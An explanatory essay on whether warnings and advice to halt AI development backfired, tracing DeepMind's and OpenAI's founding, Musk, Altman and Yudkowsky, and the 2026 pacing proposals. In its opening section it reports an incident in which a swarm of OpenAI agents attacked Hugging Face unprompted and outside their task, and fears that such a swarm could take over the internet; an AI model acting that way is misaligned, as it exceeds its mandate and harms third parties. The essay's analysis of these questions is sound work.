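# Advising AI Developers and Funders to Stop: Whether It Lowers or Raises AI Risk, and What It Costs

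## Who has been told to stop, and what it would mean for the advice to backfire

Since about 2000, people who think advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity have urged those who build, fund or govern it to slow down, stop or never start. Critics say this advice did harm, either because it drew ambitious people into the field or because only the most careful developers were likely to listen. Defenders reply that almost nobody took the advice, that rivals would have appeared anyway, or that the advice was sound but was given too weakly. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because they don't separate the kinds of advice and rarely say what they are comparing the advice with.

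### What the companies build, and why some people expect catastrophe

A frontier company builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models are very large neural networks that learn first from huge amounts of text and code, then from practicing tasks and being rewarded for success. The models can hold conversations and work as agents, which carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Companies increasingly use them to build the next model. Several companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence would do nearly all of that work better than people.

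*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints two posts that Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote before the company existed. In them he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system would more likely be indifferent to people than hostile. In pursuing some other goal, it might take the resources people live on, much as someone washing their hands kills bacteria without wishing them ill. Preventing this is part of what researchers call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.

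In 2015 that argument was about machines that did not yet exist. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two newer reasons for worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the target had nothing to do with their task. The attack hurt nobody, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He competes with OpenAI, so he has some interest in making it look bad, but he also reported similar but milder incidents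 at Anthropic.

### The advice from 2000 to 2026

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine for "relinquishment", meaning giving up dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better course. People have had much the same argument about AI ever since.

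In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, visited Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build AGI. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, recalls in an essay excerpted in Feedbagel's *A Response to Yudkowsky and Soares's AGI Safety Book* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the staff "to maybe stop", or failing that to think hard about safety. Goertzel is recalling a visit from a quarter of a century ago, but the "maybe" fits Yudkowsky's views at the time. Yudkowsky's own institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began that year hoping to bring about superhuman AI quickly, and turned to alignment only around 2003.

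Both warnings and AI companies multiplied over the next fifteen years. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) traces the origins of DeepMind and OpenAI partly to Yudkowsky's influence. Public calls to slow down came later, including a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky responded that six months was far too short. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year a public statement, which no head of a US frontier company signed, called for a ban on superintelligence.

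Then the people who had been told to stop began to give the advice themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for government help in developing ways to slow AI down. On 12 September, the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House preferred a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six firms signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

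Four positions recur in the dispute:

- Yudkowsky and MIRI want an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.
- Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, holds more tentatively that trying to slow dangerous AI is probably worthwhile. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects above all to people dismissing the idea before they have thought about it.
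- Builders such as Amodei want to develop AI carefully and more slowly. Stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", writes Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, who relies instead on a race to the top, in which a safety-minded company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards safer practice.
- Opponents of any slowdown include the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fortune (2023) placed firmly in the "accelerationist" camp. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to their own advantage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

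### A warning is not advice to stop

A warning is a statement that advanced AI is dangerous, which leaves open what the hearer should do. Advice to stop is a recommendation that a particular actor pause, slow down, defund or leave the work, or not start it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that Elon Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger. He was warning people and paying for research, but not telling anyone to stop.

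Altman's case shows why the difference matters. His 2015 posts warned about as strongly as anyone has, but he asked for regulation, which in an ideal world would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an email of 25 May 2015 in which he told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI launched that December.

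The email rests on the beliefs that AI is momentous and dangerous, that nobody can prevent it, and that it matters who builds it first. The warning supplies the first belief and perhaps some of the third. Anyone who advises stopping has to assume the second is false. So a man who hears the warning and founds a company has considered stopping and rejected it. If OpenAI made the world more dangerous, that may count against the warning and against giving advice that people are likely to ignore. It isn't evidence of what happens when a founder is told to stop and does.

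Few people may have been telling AI developers to stop before 2022. Grace wrote at the end of that year that, among the people she knew who feared extinction from AI, strategies for actively slowing it had "historically been dismissed and ignored", although the milder rule of not speeding it up was popular. She noted that this was one person's view of a large community. If her impression is even roughly right, founders before 2022 mostly heard warnings about AI rather than advice to stop, and critics are wrong to blame "telling people to stop" for the companies of the 2010s.

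Some advice is about how to build AI. In January 2016 an unidentified correspondent wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew closer, but that sharing everything was still useful for recruitment. He may already have thought so, so the exchange is weak evidence that the advice influenced him. It does show that people who had already rejected the larger request not to build AI partly agreed with a narrower one.

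### Whom, what, on what condition, and how

How someone can act on advice to stop depends on their role. A founder can decline to start. A funder can withhold money or move it, and Grace suggests shifting investment from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them. An employee can refuse the work or leave. One Anthropic researcher left shortly before the September 2026 announcements and publicly warned about the danger. A government differs from the others because it can bind people who never agreed with the advice.

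The demands vary just as much. "Do not start", "leave" and "defund" are forms of withdrawal. A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models, whereas pacing, the term used in the 2026 proposals, means slowing capability gains without halting them. Amodei can therefore argue for slowing down and against pausing without contradicting himself, although the distinction is less clear in practice. His own later plan, for example, has a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

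Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping with no assurance that rivals will do the same, and a conditional commitment is a promise to slow or stop if named others do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but their proposals depend on one another's cooperation and to some extent on regulation. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

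| Case | Addressee | Demand | Condition | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky at Webmind, 2000 | Founder and staff | Stop, or else work on safety | Alone | Private |
| Joy's article, 2000 | Scientists and governments | Give up whole lines of research | Everyone, with verification | Public |
| Grace's suggestions, 2022 | Researchers, funders, hardware makers and others | Stop advancing AI, or move effort elsewhere | Alone or together | Public |
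| Open letter, 2023 | Frontier companies | Pause for six months | All at once | Public |
| Yudkowsky's answer to it, 2023 | Governments | Halt with no end date | Worldwide | Public |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US government | Develop the means to slow down | International | Public |

Whether advice is public or private matters partly because it affects what evidence survives. Public advice also reaches people it wasn't meant for, including some who will treat a description of world-altering power as a reason to pursue it. Private advice reaches one person and usually leaves no record unless somebody writes a memoir or files a lawsuit. A would-be founder who took a friend's advice in 2012 and never started the company does not appear in histories of AI. The known cases of private advice therefore over-represent failures, by an amount nobody can estimate.

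### When advice backfires

Advice backfires if it leaves the risk higher than it would have been under a stated alternative. Advice that changes nothing has failed but not backfired. The alternative might be silence, different advice, or the same advice given later, and whether the advice backfired can depend on which one is chosen. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if the adviser says nothing, 9 percent if she tells a founder to stop, and 8 percent if she asks him to publish less. Telling him to stop lowers the risk compared with silence but backfires compared with asking him to publish less.

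An adviser has to choose before she knows whether anyone will listen, so the useful test is one of expected value. Let *p* be the chance that the hearer heeds the advice, *B* the risk removed if he does, and *C* the risk added by having spoken if he does not, with *B* and *C* in percentage points and measured against silence. The expected reduction in risk is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

and it is zero when *p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*). Take invented numbers again: heeded advice removes 4 points and ignored advice adds 0.5. The break-even chance is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 11 percent. At a 20 percent chance of being heeded, speaking lowers the expected risk by 0.4 points. At 5 percent it raises it by a little under 0.3. Nobody has measured *B* or *C* for any real piece of advice, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. It does show which quantity a given argument is about.

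Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if the hearer did not, reduces *B*. If a rival would restore three of the four points, *B* falls to 1 and the break-even chance triples to 33 percent. *B* can even be negative. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones reach advanced AI first. Where that holds, following the advice does harm, and a more persuasive adviser does more of it. *C* can be negative too. If Goertzel had ignored the request to stop but taken safety more seriously because of the visit, the advice would have done some good even though he rejected it, and giving it would have been worthwhile whatever the chance that he would stop.

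If asking for more safety testing would reliably remove 0.4 points of risk, advice to stop has to lower expected risk by more than that, rather than just lower it. With the original figures, it would need at least a 20 percent chance of being heeded.

Waiting is the hardest alternative to evaluate because it changes several quantities at once. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense", since researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. On that view, *B* was small in 2023 and has grown since, but *p* may have fallen. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping was difficult partly because the number of actors building the technology was rising fast and the cost of building it fell every year. An adviser who waits until a pause would be most useful may have to persuade many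 more people.

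## How warnings about AI drew people into building it

In February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman thought the world would be safest if AGI came soon and improved gradually, so he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

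Altman had reasons to say so whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and the remark portrayed him as partly responsible for the company he was criticizing. The line about the Peace Prize also makes sense only if hastening AGI was good, and the two men disagreed about that. Still, Altman helped found OpenAI, so he knows something about why it exists, though he is a less reliable source on DeepMind's early funding.

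Altman's broadest claim, that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, is hard to believe because Yudkowsky built none of the systems. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a paper in the fall of 2012 on a neural network that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The three then auctioned their services, and stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Baidu and Microsoft had also bid. These companies wanted the technology because it worked, and would presumably have wanted it without Yudkowsky's writing. Altman's narrower claims about DeepMind and OpenAI are more plausible.

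### How DeepMind met its first investor

Yudkowsky's institute was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Even after its founders stopped trying to hasten the singularity, they continued to associate with people who wanted AGI as soon as possible. From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which attracted people worried about AGI as well as people eager for it. Peter Thiel, an investor who had made his fortune from PayPal and Facebook, helped fund the conference.

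DeepMind had three founders: Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games; Shane Legg, a computer scientist who helped to popularize the term AGI; and Mustafa Suleyman. Of the three, Legg knew people at the Summit. He took Hassabis there and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis gave a talk at the conference in August 2010. The database LittleSis says he met Thiel there, while Metz and colleagues place their conversation at a cocktail party in Thiel's house. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major backers.

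The introduction is well established, since Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and Mallaby's account agrees with theirs. How much the introduction mattered is less certain. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year", so he had picked out Thiel long before and would probably have reached him some other way. Thiel would have been harder to replace, since few investors cared about AI in 2010. He was easy to find at an AI conference partly because he had been supporting Yudkowsky's institute for years. The institute probably helped DeepMind get its first money sooner. It may have been the reason DeepMind got any, though nobody can show that.

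Thiel doesn't seem to have funded DeepMind because Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings frightened him. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history on LessWrong says he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. In a later lecture reported by Gizmodo, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", though his opinions may have changed by then. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did take Yudkowsky's warnings seriously, and he also invested in DeepMind. But in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

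The founders' own motives were mixed. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis had worked on AI for games as a teenager and taken a doctorate in neuroscience partly to find a better way of building AI. Legg was much closer to Yudkowsky's circle. In a 2011 interview he named AI as his number one risk for the century, but by then he had also been interested in building AGI for about a decade. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks uniquely placed them to protect the world. The warnings gave them that belief, or at least helped to, but they already wanted to build AGI.

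### What Musk did after Hassabis warned him

Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines. The two met in 2012 at a conference organized by Thiel's investment fund, and they had lunch at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow the colonists and destroy them there. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt from Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then decided that Hassabis might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it ...".

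This episode ties a warning to money for building AI more closely than any other, but the warning came from Hassabis, who was running a company that needed investors. Telling a billionaire that your field may decide the fate of humanity is a good way to interest him in it. If Musk had heard the same warning from a philosopher, the philosopher would have had no company for him to invest in.

The investment may also have drawn Google to DeepMind, which Musk didn't want. Within weeks of investing, he was talking about DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and both reviews of Mallaby's book say that he bragged about his stake. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy the company, he and a friend tried to finance a rival bid, but Google, which had offered $650 million, bought it anyway. Musk's bragging may not have mattered much, since Metz and colleagues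 report that a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing Atari games made Page want the company, and Facebook was also trying to buy it.

Musk next heard the case for worry from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* argued that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control. Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. He told Isaacson that he met President Obama that May and suggested regulating AI, and that Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it.

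Musk is the only source for that last story. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk had told Isaacson the same story before he sued, so he did not make it up for the jury. If it is true, he had by then responded to the warnings roughly as the people giving them would have wanted, by paying for research and asking for rules.

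Altman had also been reading *Superintelligence*, which he recommended in his 2015 blog posts. He thanked several people for commenting on drafts of the posts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time. So Yudkowsky's ideas reached Altman before OpenAI existed, partly through Bostrom and Muehlhauser. It is less clear whether they were "critical" to founding it. In his 2015 emails to Musk, Altman mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky.

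### Musk agreed to the plan before the famous quarrel

Musk has often said that he and Page were arguing about AI at a birthday party in Napa Valley when Page, who thought digital minds might be as valuable as human ones, called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that this insult is "the reason OpenAI exists."

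Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, date it to July 2015, and Musk also testified that the conversation took place in 2015. The later date casts doubt on Musk's story because emails from that summer have survived.

| Date in 2015 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk gives $10 million for AI safety research | Public announcement |
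| May | Musk meets Obama | Isaacson, from Musk |
| 25 May | Altman proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk | Email |
| 24 June | Altman sets out the new lab's mission and governance, and Musk replies "Agree on all" | Email |
| July | Musk and Page quarrel in Napa Valley | Metz and colleagues |
| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX, with Musk present | Metz and colleagues |
| 11 December | OpenAI launches | Email |

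If the party took place in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the project and Musk had accepted before Page insulted him. The quarrel may have made Musk more determined. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to the lab. If Isaacson's date is right, the insult came two years before the proposal and would be only one of several reasons Musk had for distrusting Google.

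Musk's account of how the friendship ended also casts doubt on the importance of the insult, because it suggests that the friendship survived the insult and ended over OpenAI. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling an interviewer that "the breaking of the friendship was over OpenAI", particularly his recruiting of Ilya Sutskever from Google. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports similar testimony from 2026, in which he said that Page refused to speak to him again after that.

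Google had agreed to create an ethics board so that outsiders could keep an eye on DeepMind's technology. On the date that Metz and colleagues give, the board met seven weeks after Musk had written "Agree on all" to a plan for a rival lab, so he had agreed to compete before he attended. Isaacson's account suggests instead that Musk tried everything else before he decided to build. In that account, the board's only meeting convinced Musk that it was worthless, and he then began holding dinners about how to counter Google, went to Obama, and finally turned to Altman. Mallaby describes Hassabis as furious that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross" him, though the emails can't show what Musk used.

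Plans for the new lab led Altman and Musk to put off a public letter on regulation that they had been discussing. Both men believed AI was dangerous and had called for regulation. In his email of 24 June, Altman wrote that the lab's mission "would be to create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement", and suggested waiting to release the letter until the lab was under way.

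### The trial did not settle why OpenAI exists

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after losing a struggle for control. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its mission as a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. It would help Musk's claim if the jury believed he had founded a charity to protect humanity, and OpenAI's defense if they believed he had wanted the company for himself. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake and wanted control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

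On 18 May the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided what the founders had intended. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that Musk promised to appeal.

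The testimony is most believable where the two sides agree on points that go against their interests, or at least don't serve them. Musk said he feared Google. Altman said they started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to evidence filed before the trial, the two had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the companies run by Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg.

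The founders' private messages from before they fell out are even better evidence. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. He was urging Brockman to pay researchers more at the time, which gave him a reason to sound alarmed, but the lawsuit was still years away. In 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk himself wanted too much power, they reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship and that he had worried about Hassabis creating one. Three of OpenAI's founders therefore described the same fear in private.

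### Three ways a warning can recruit builders

The founding of these companies suggests three mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A warning that a machine might take over the world implies that a machine could be that powerful, and ambitious people can take this as a sign that a very large prize is within reach. Musk seems to fit this pattern. He had not considered superintelligent AI a threat before Hassabis raised it, and he invested almost at once. Altman's posts and his first email suggest that he too saw AI as the most important thing happening. DeepMind's founders fit the pattern badly, since they were already set on building AGI.

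The warnings made AI look more important than its early products did, but they did less to persuade people that powerful AI was near. Bostrom's book did not predict superintelligence within a few years. When Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, the reason he gave was DeepMind's resources. Powerful AI seemed close mostly because people could see what neural networks were starting to do and how much Google was paying for them.

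The second mechanism, in which people build AGI so that the wrong people don't get there first, has the best evidence. Altman reasoned this way in his first email, Musk accepted the argument, and the founders kept repeating it in private. This argument relied mainly on warnings about who would control AI. If the danger is that nobody has solved alignment, a second company helps little unless it is much more careful than the first. In 2015 the first company was DeepMind, whose leader, Hassabis, had taught Musk to worry about AI. Hassabis's concern about safety didn't remove the fear that Google might rule the world through DeepMind, so there was still a reason to compete.

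The same reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to be in charge. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, later sought control of OpenAI, and in 2023 founded xAI. He may have done so because he thinks only he can be trusted with AI, or because he simply wants to own it. Mallaby takes the harsher view, that if Musk "couldn't be the one to build AI, he wanted nobody to do so". The evidence doesn't show which motive he had, and Musk himself may not know. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to give a warning, because an ambitious listener can use the danger as a justification whether or not he believes in it.

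People who warn about AI also draw others into building it through introductions, because they know investors, researchers and each other. For DeepMind, this is the best documented mechanism. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis then met Musk through a conference held by Thiel's fund, and Musk talked to Page. But an optimistic conference about AGI would have led to the same introductions. The Singularity Summit was partly that, so some of what critics blame on warnings came from bringing AGI enthusiasts together with rich men.

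OpenAI relied on its cause more to recruit staff than to get introductions. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for the people he had recruited. He raised their pay and told Musk that the mood was good because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". Two months later, Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus some stock in Altman's start-up incubator. The cause evidently helped a lot with hiring, but how much of its appeal came from fear is less clear. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the launch were about benefiting humanity and spreading AI widely, and did not mention extinction.

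Elon Musk's case is the best evidence that a warning can bring more money into building AI than into making it safe. He insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because anything near $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI (2024), he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so he supplied less than a third of the nonprofit's money. He still gave OpenAI about four times what he had given the Future of Life Institute for safety research.

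But people who did not fear AI also built it on a huge scale. Page dismissed Musk's worries as sentimental and bought DeepMind. Zuckerberg, who called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, tried to buy DeepMind and was hiring researchers at salaries OpenAI could not match. The warnings affected who joined the field and on what terms, but they don't explain why the field existed. Whether OpenAI's arrival made matters worse depends on what Google and Facebook would have done without it.

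### Hardly anyone told these founders to stop

In 2000, Yudkowsky visited Webmind and asked the company to stop building AGI, the only clear request of this kind in this history. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked at Webmind around that time and may have heard the request. If he did, he is the closest example of a DeepMind founder who was advised to stop and went ahead, although the advice was meant for Webmind and came ten years before DeepMind was founded.

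By 2010 Yudkowsky was introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor. He may have expressed doubts to them in private, but helping a company raise money is close to the opposite of advising it not to start. During the call from the closet, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell to Google, telling him that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Hassabis rejected this advice, but Musk was not asking him to stop, since he wanted DeepMind to continue under a different owner.

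Altman himself raised the question of stopping and answered it in the next sentence. In the pre-launch emails between OpenAI's founders that the lawsuit made public, no one advises against starting the company. Muehlhauser and Amodei had read drafts of posts in which Altman asked governments to regulate AI, and they had no obvious reason to think he was about to build it. Amodei later joined OpenAI, then left to found Anthropic. If anyone privately told Altman not to build AGI, neither he nor they have said so publicly.

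When Metz and colleagues asked Suleyman about the apparent contradiction of fearing a technology and building it, he gave the answer that builders generally give. He said that huge benefits were to come and that the goal was to reduce the downsides, not to eliminate the technology or pause its development. He was speaking in 2023, when people were publicly demanding a pause, so his reply doesn't show that anyone had asked for one in 2010.

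The LessWrong review quotes a conversation from Mallaby's book in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He already accepted that the technology was dangerous, so a stronger warning would have added little. To dissuade Altman, someone would have had to convince him that AI could be stopped, or that his joining the race would make it worse. No one tries to do either in the surviving emails from 2015.

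## Did the founding of OpenAI make the danger worse?

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else its founders had done was negligible compared with their part in it. He was arguing about whether billionaires, mainly Musk, deserve their social status. The thread gave few reasons for his claim about OpenAI. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021), a LessWrong forum discussion of the thread, mentions his belief that the launch had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI, and several commenters wanted to know what he meant.

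Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew many people working on AI risk, had already given a fuller argument in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). Put together, the thread and the essay come to something like this:

1. Before OpenAI launched, DeepMind was a fairly cautious company with a lead long enough to spend on safety.
2. A second well-funded company turned that lead into a race.
3. Racing leaves less time for safety work before AI becomes dangerous.
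4. Without OpenAI, no comparable rival would have appeared soon.
5. OpenAI's benefits did not make up for the harm.

Neither man numbers his claims, and neither argues for the fourth, although the conclusion depends on it. The comparison is with a world in which OpenAI was never founded but the people who worked there still exist. Sutskever, for example, would presumably have stayed at Google.

Hoffman was less sure of this than his title suggests. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if he changed his mind, and he thought it more likely than not that neither company was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by diverting money and attention from alignment research. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of that research, had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in exchange for a board seat. The grant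 was bigger than its recent grants to four AI risk organizations combined. But OpenAI went on to build the kind of model that now worries Amodei and his colleagues, so the argument about racing has turned out to matter more.

### Could DeepMind have waited?

Hoffman thought that DeepMind, with "a comfortable lead on everyone else", could have taken its time and checked its work if it seemed about to do something really dangerous. To slow down, DeepMind would have had to notice the danger and then persuade Google, which already owned it when OpenAI launched, to accept the delay. Hassabis might not have been free to use the lead, even if he had wanted to be cautious.

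There is some evidence that Google could hold back. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) notes that Google did not release its language model PaLM as a product, though it was probably the most powerful in the world at one point. But a company can keep improving a model without releasing it, and Google may have had commercial reasons for waiting. DeepMind also publicized its work. In the 2021 discussion, one person asked whether OpenAI's 2020 announcement of the language model GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's 2016 announcement of AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go, but nobody gave him a clear answer.

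A single leader might also have been dangerous because it could have misused its power. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". OpenAI's founders feared the same thing, but they were his competitors, and Kokotajlo may have got the idea from them. Nothing else in the known history suggests that Hassabis had such a plan. Still, anyone who wanted DeepMind to keep its lead was trusting Hassabis and Google with a great deal of power.

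Hoffman's argument can still hold despite most of this, because it doesn't depend on DeepMind having been very safe. He wrote that a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was on its own, because a company with time to spare can at least consider using that time. That seems right, but if DeepMind would have used only a little of its lead, OpenAI reduced safety only a little by taking the lead away.

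### When the race began

Hoffman describes a race as a problem of mutual distrust, in which each team has more reason to trust itself than its rival. If one team sees the other hurrying, it may skip some safety checks to finish first, which gives the other team a reason to hurry too.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI made the danger worse comes from seven years after its founding. The journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, writes that Google and Facebook "hastily launched product development cycles" in response to the shock of ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023. OpenAI could have existed without releasing ChatGPT when it did, so the rush counts more heavily against the release than against the founding.

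There is less evidence for the years before ChatGPT. When someone in the 2021 discussion asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed, the person who replied said the danger of an arms race had gone up, but didn't name any agreement or joint project that had ended. Another commenter doubted that cooperation had much of a future in those years even without OpenAI. If there was a spirit of cooperation before December 2015, it probably consisted of a few people who knew each other and felt they were on the same side. That may have been worth something, but Musk already distrusted Google by then, and his distrust led to OpenAI, which then caused more distrust.

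A supporter of Yudkowsky's view made a more specific case in the same discussion. He argued that because of OpenAI there were two leading AGI companies to coordinate instead of one, though he conceded that more would plausibly have appeared before the crucial period anyway. He said OpenAI's published work on scaling, which found that language models improve predictably with more size and training data, had encouraged other companies to enter the field and opened up ways of making money that would attract still more. OpenAI had also helped spread the idea that companies should share their AI research with everybody, which might make it harder for a company to keep a dangerous result secret.

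Yudkowsky especially criticized OpenAI's openness. In a remark collected by Quotewise, he calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had acted as if the danger were a secret elite getting hold of AI, when the danger was that nobody knew how to build it properly. Publishing research is a sensible answer to the founders' main worry about who would control AI, but if any sufficiently powerful AI would escape human control, publishing just lets more people build one.

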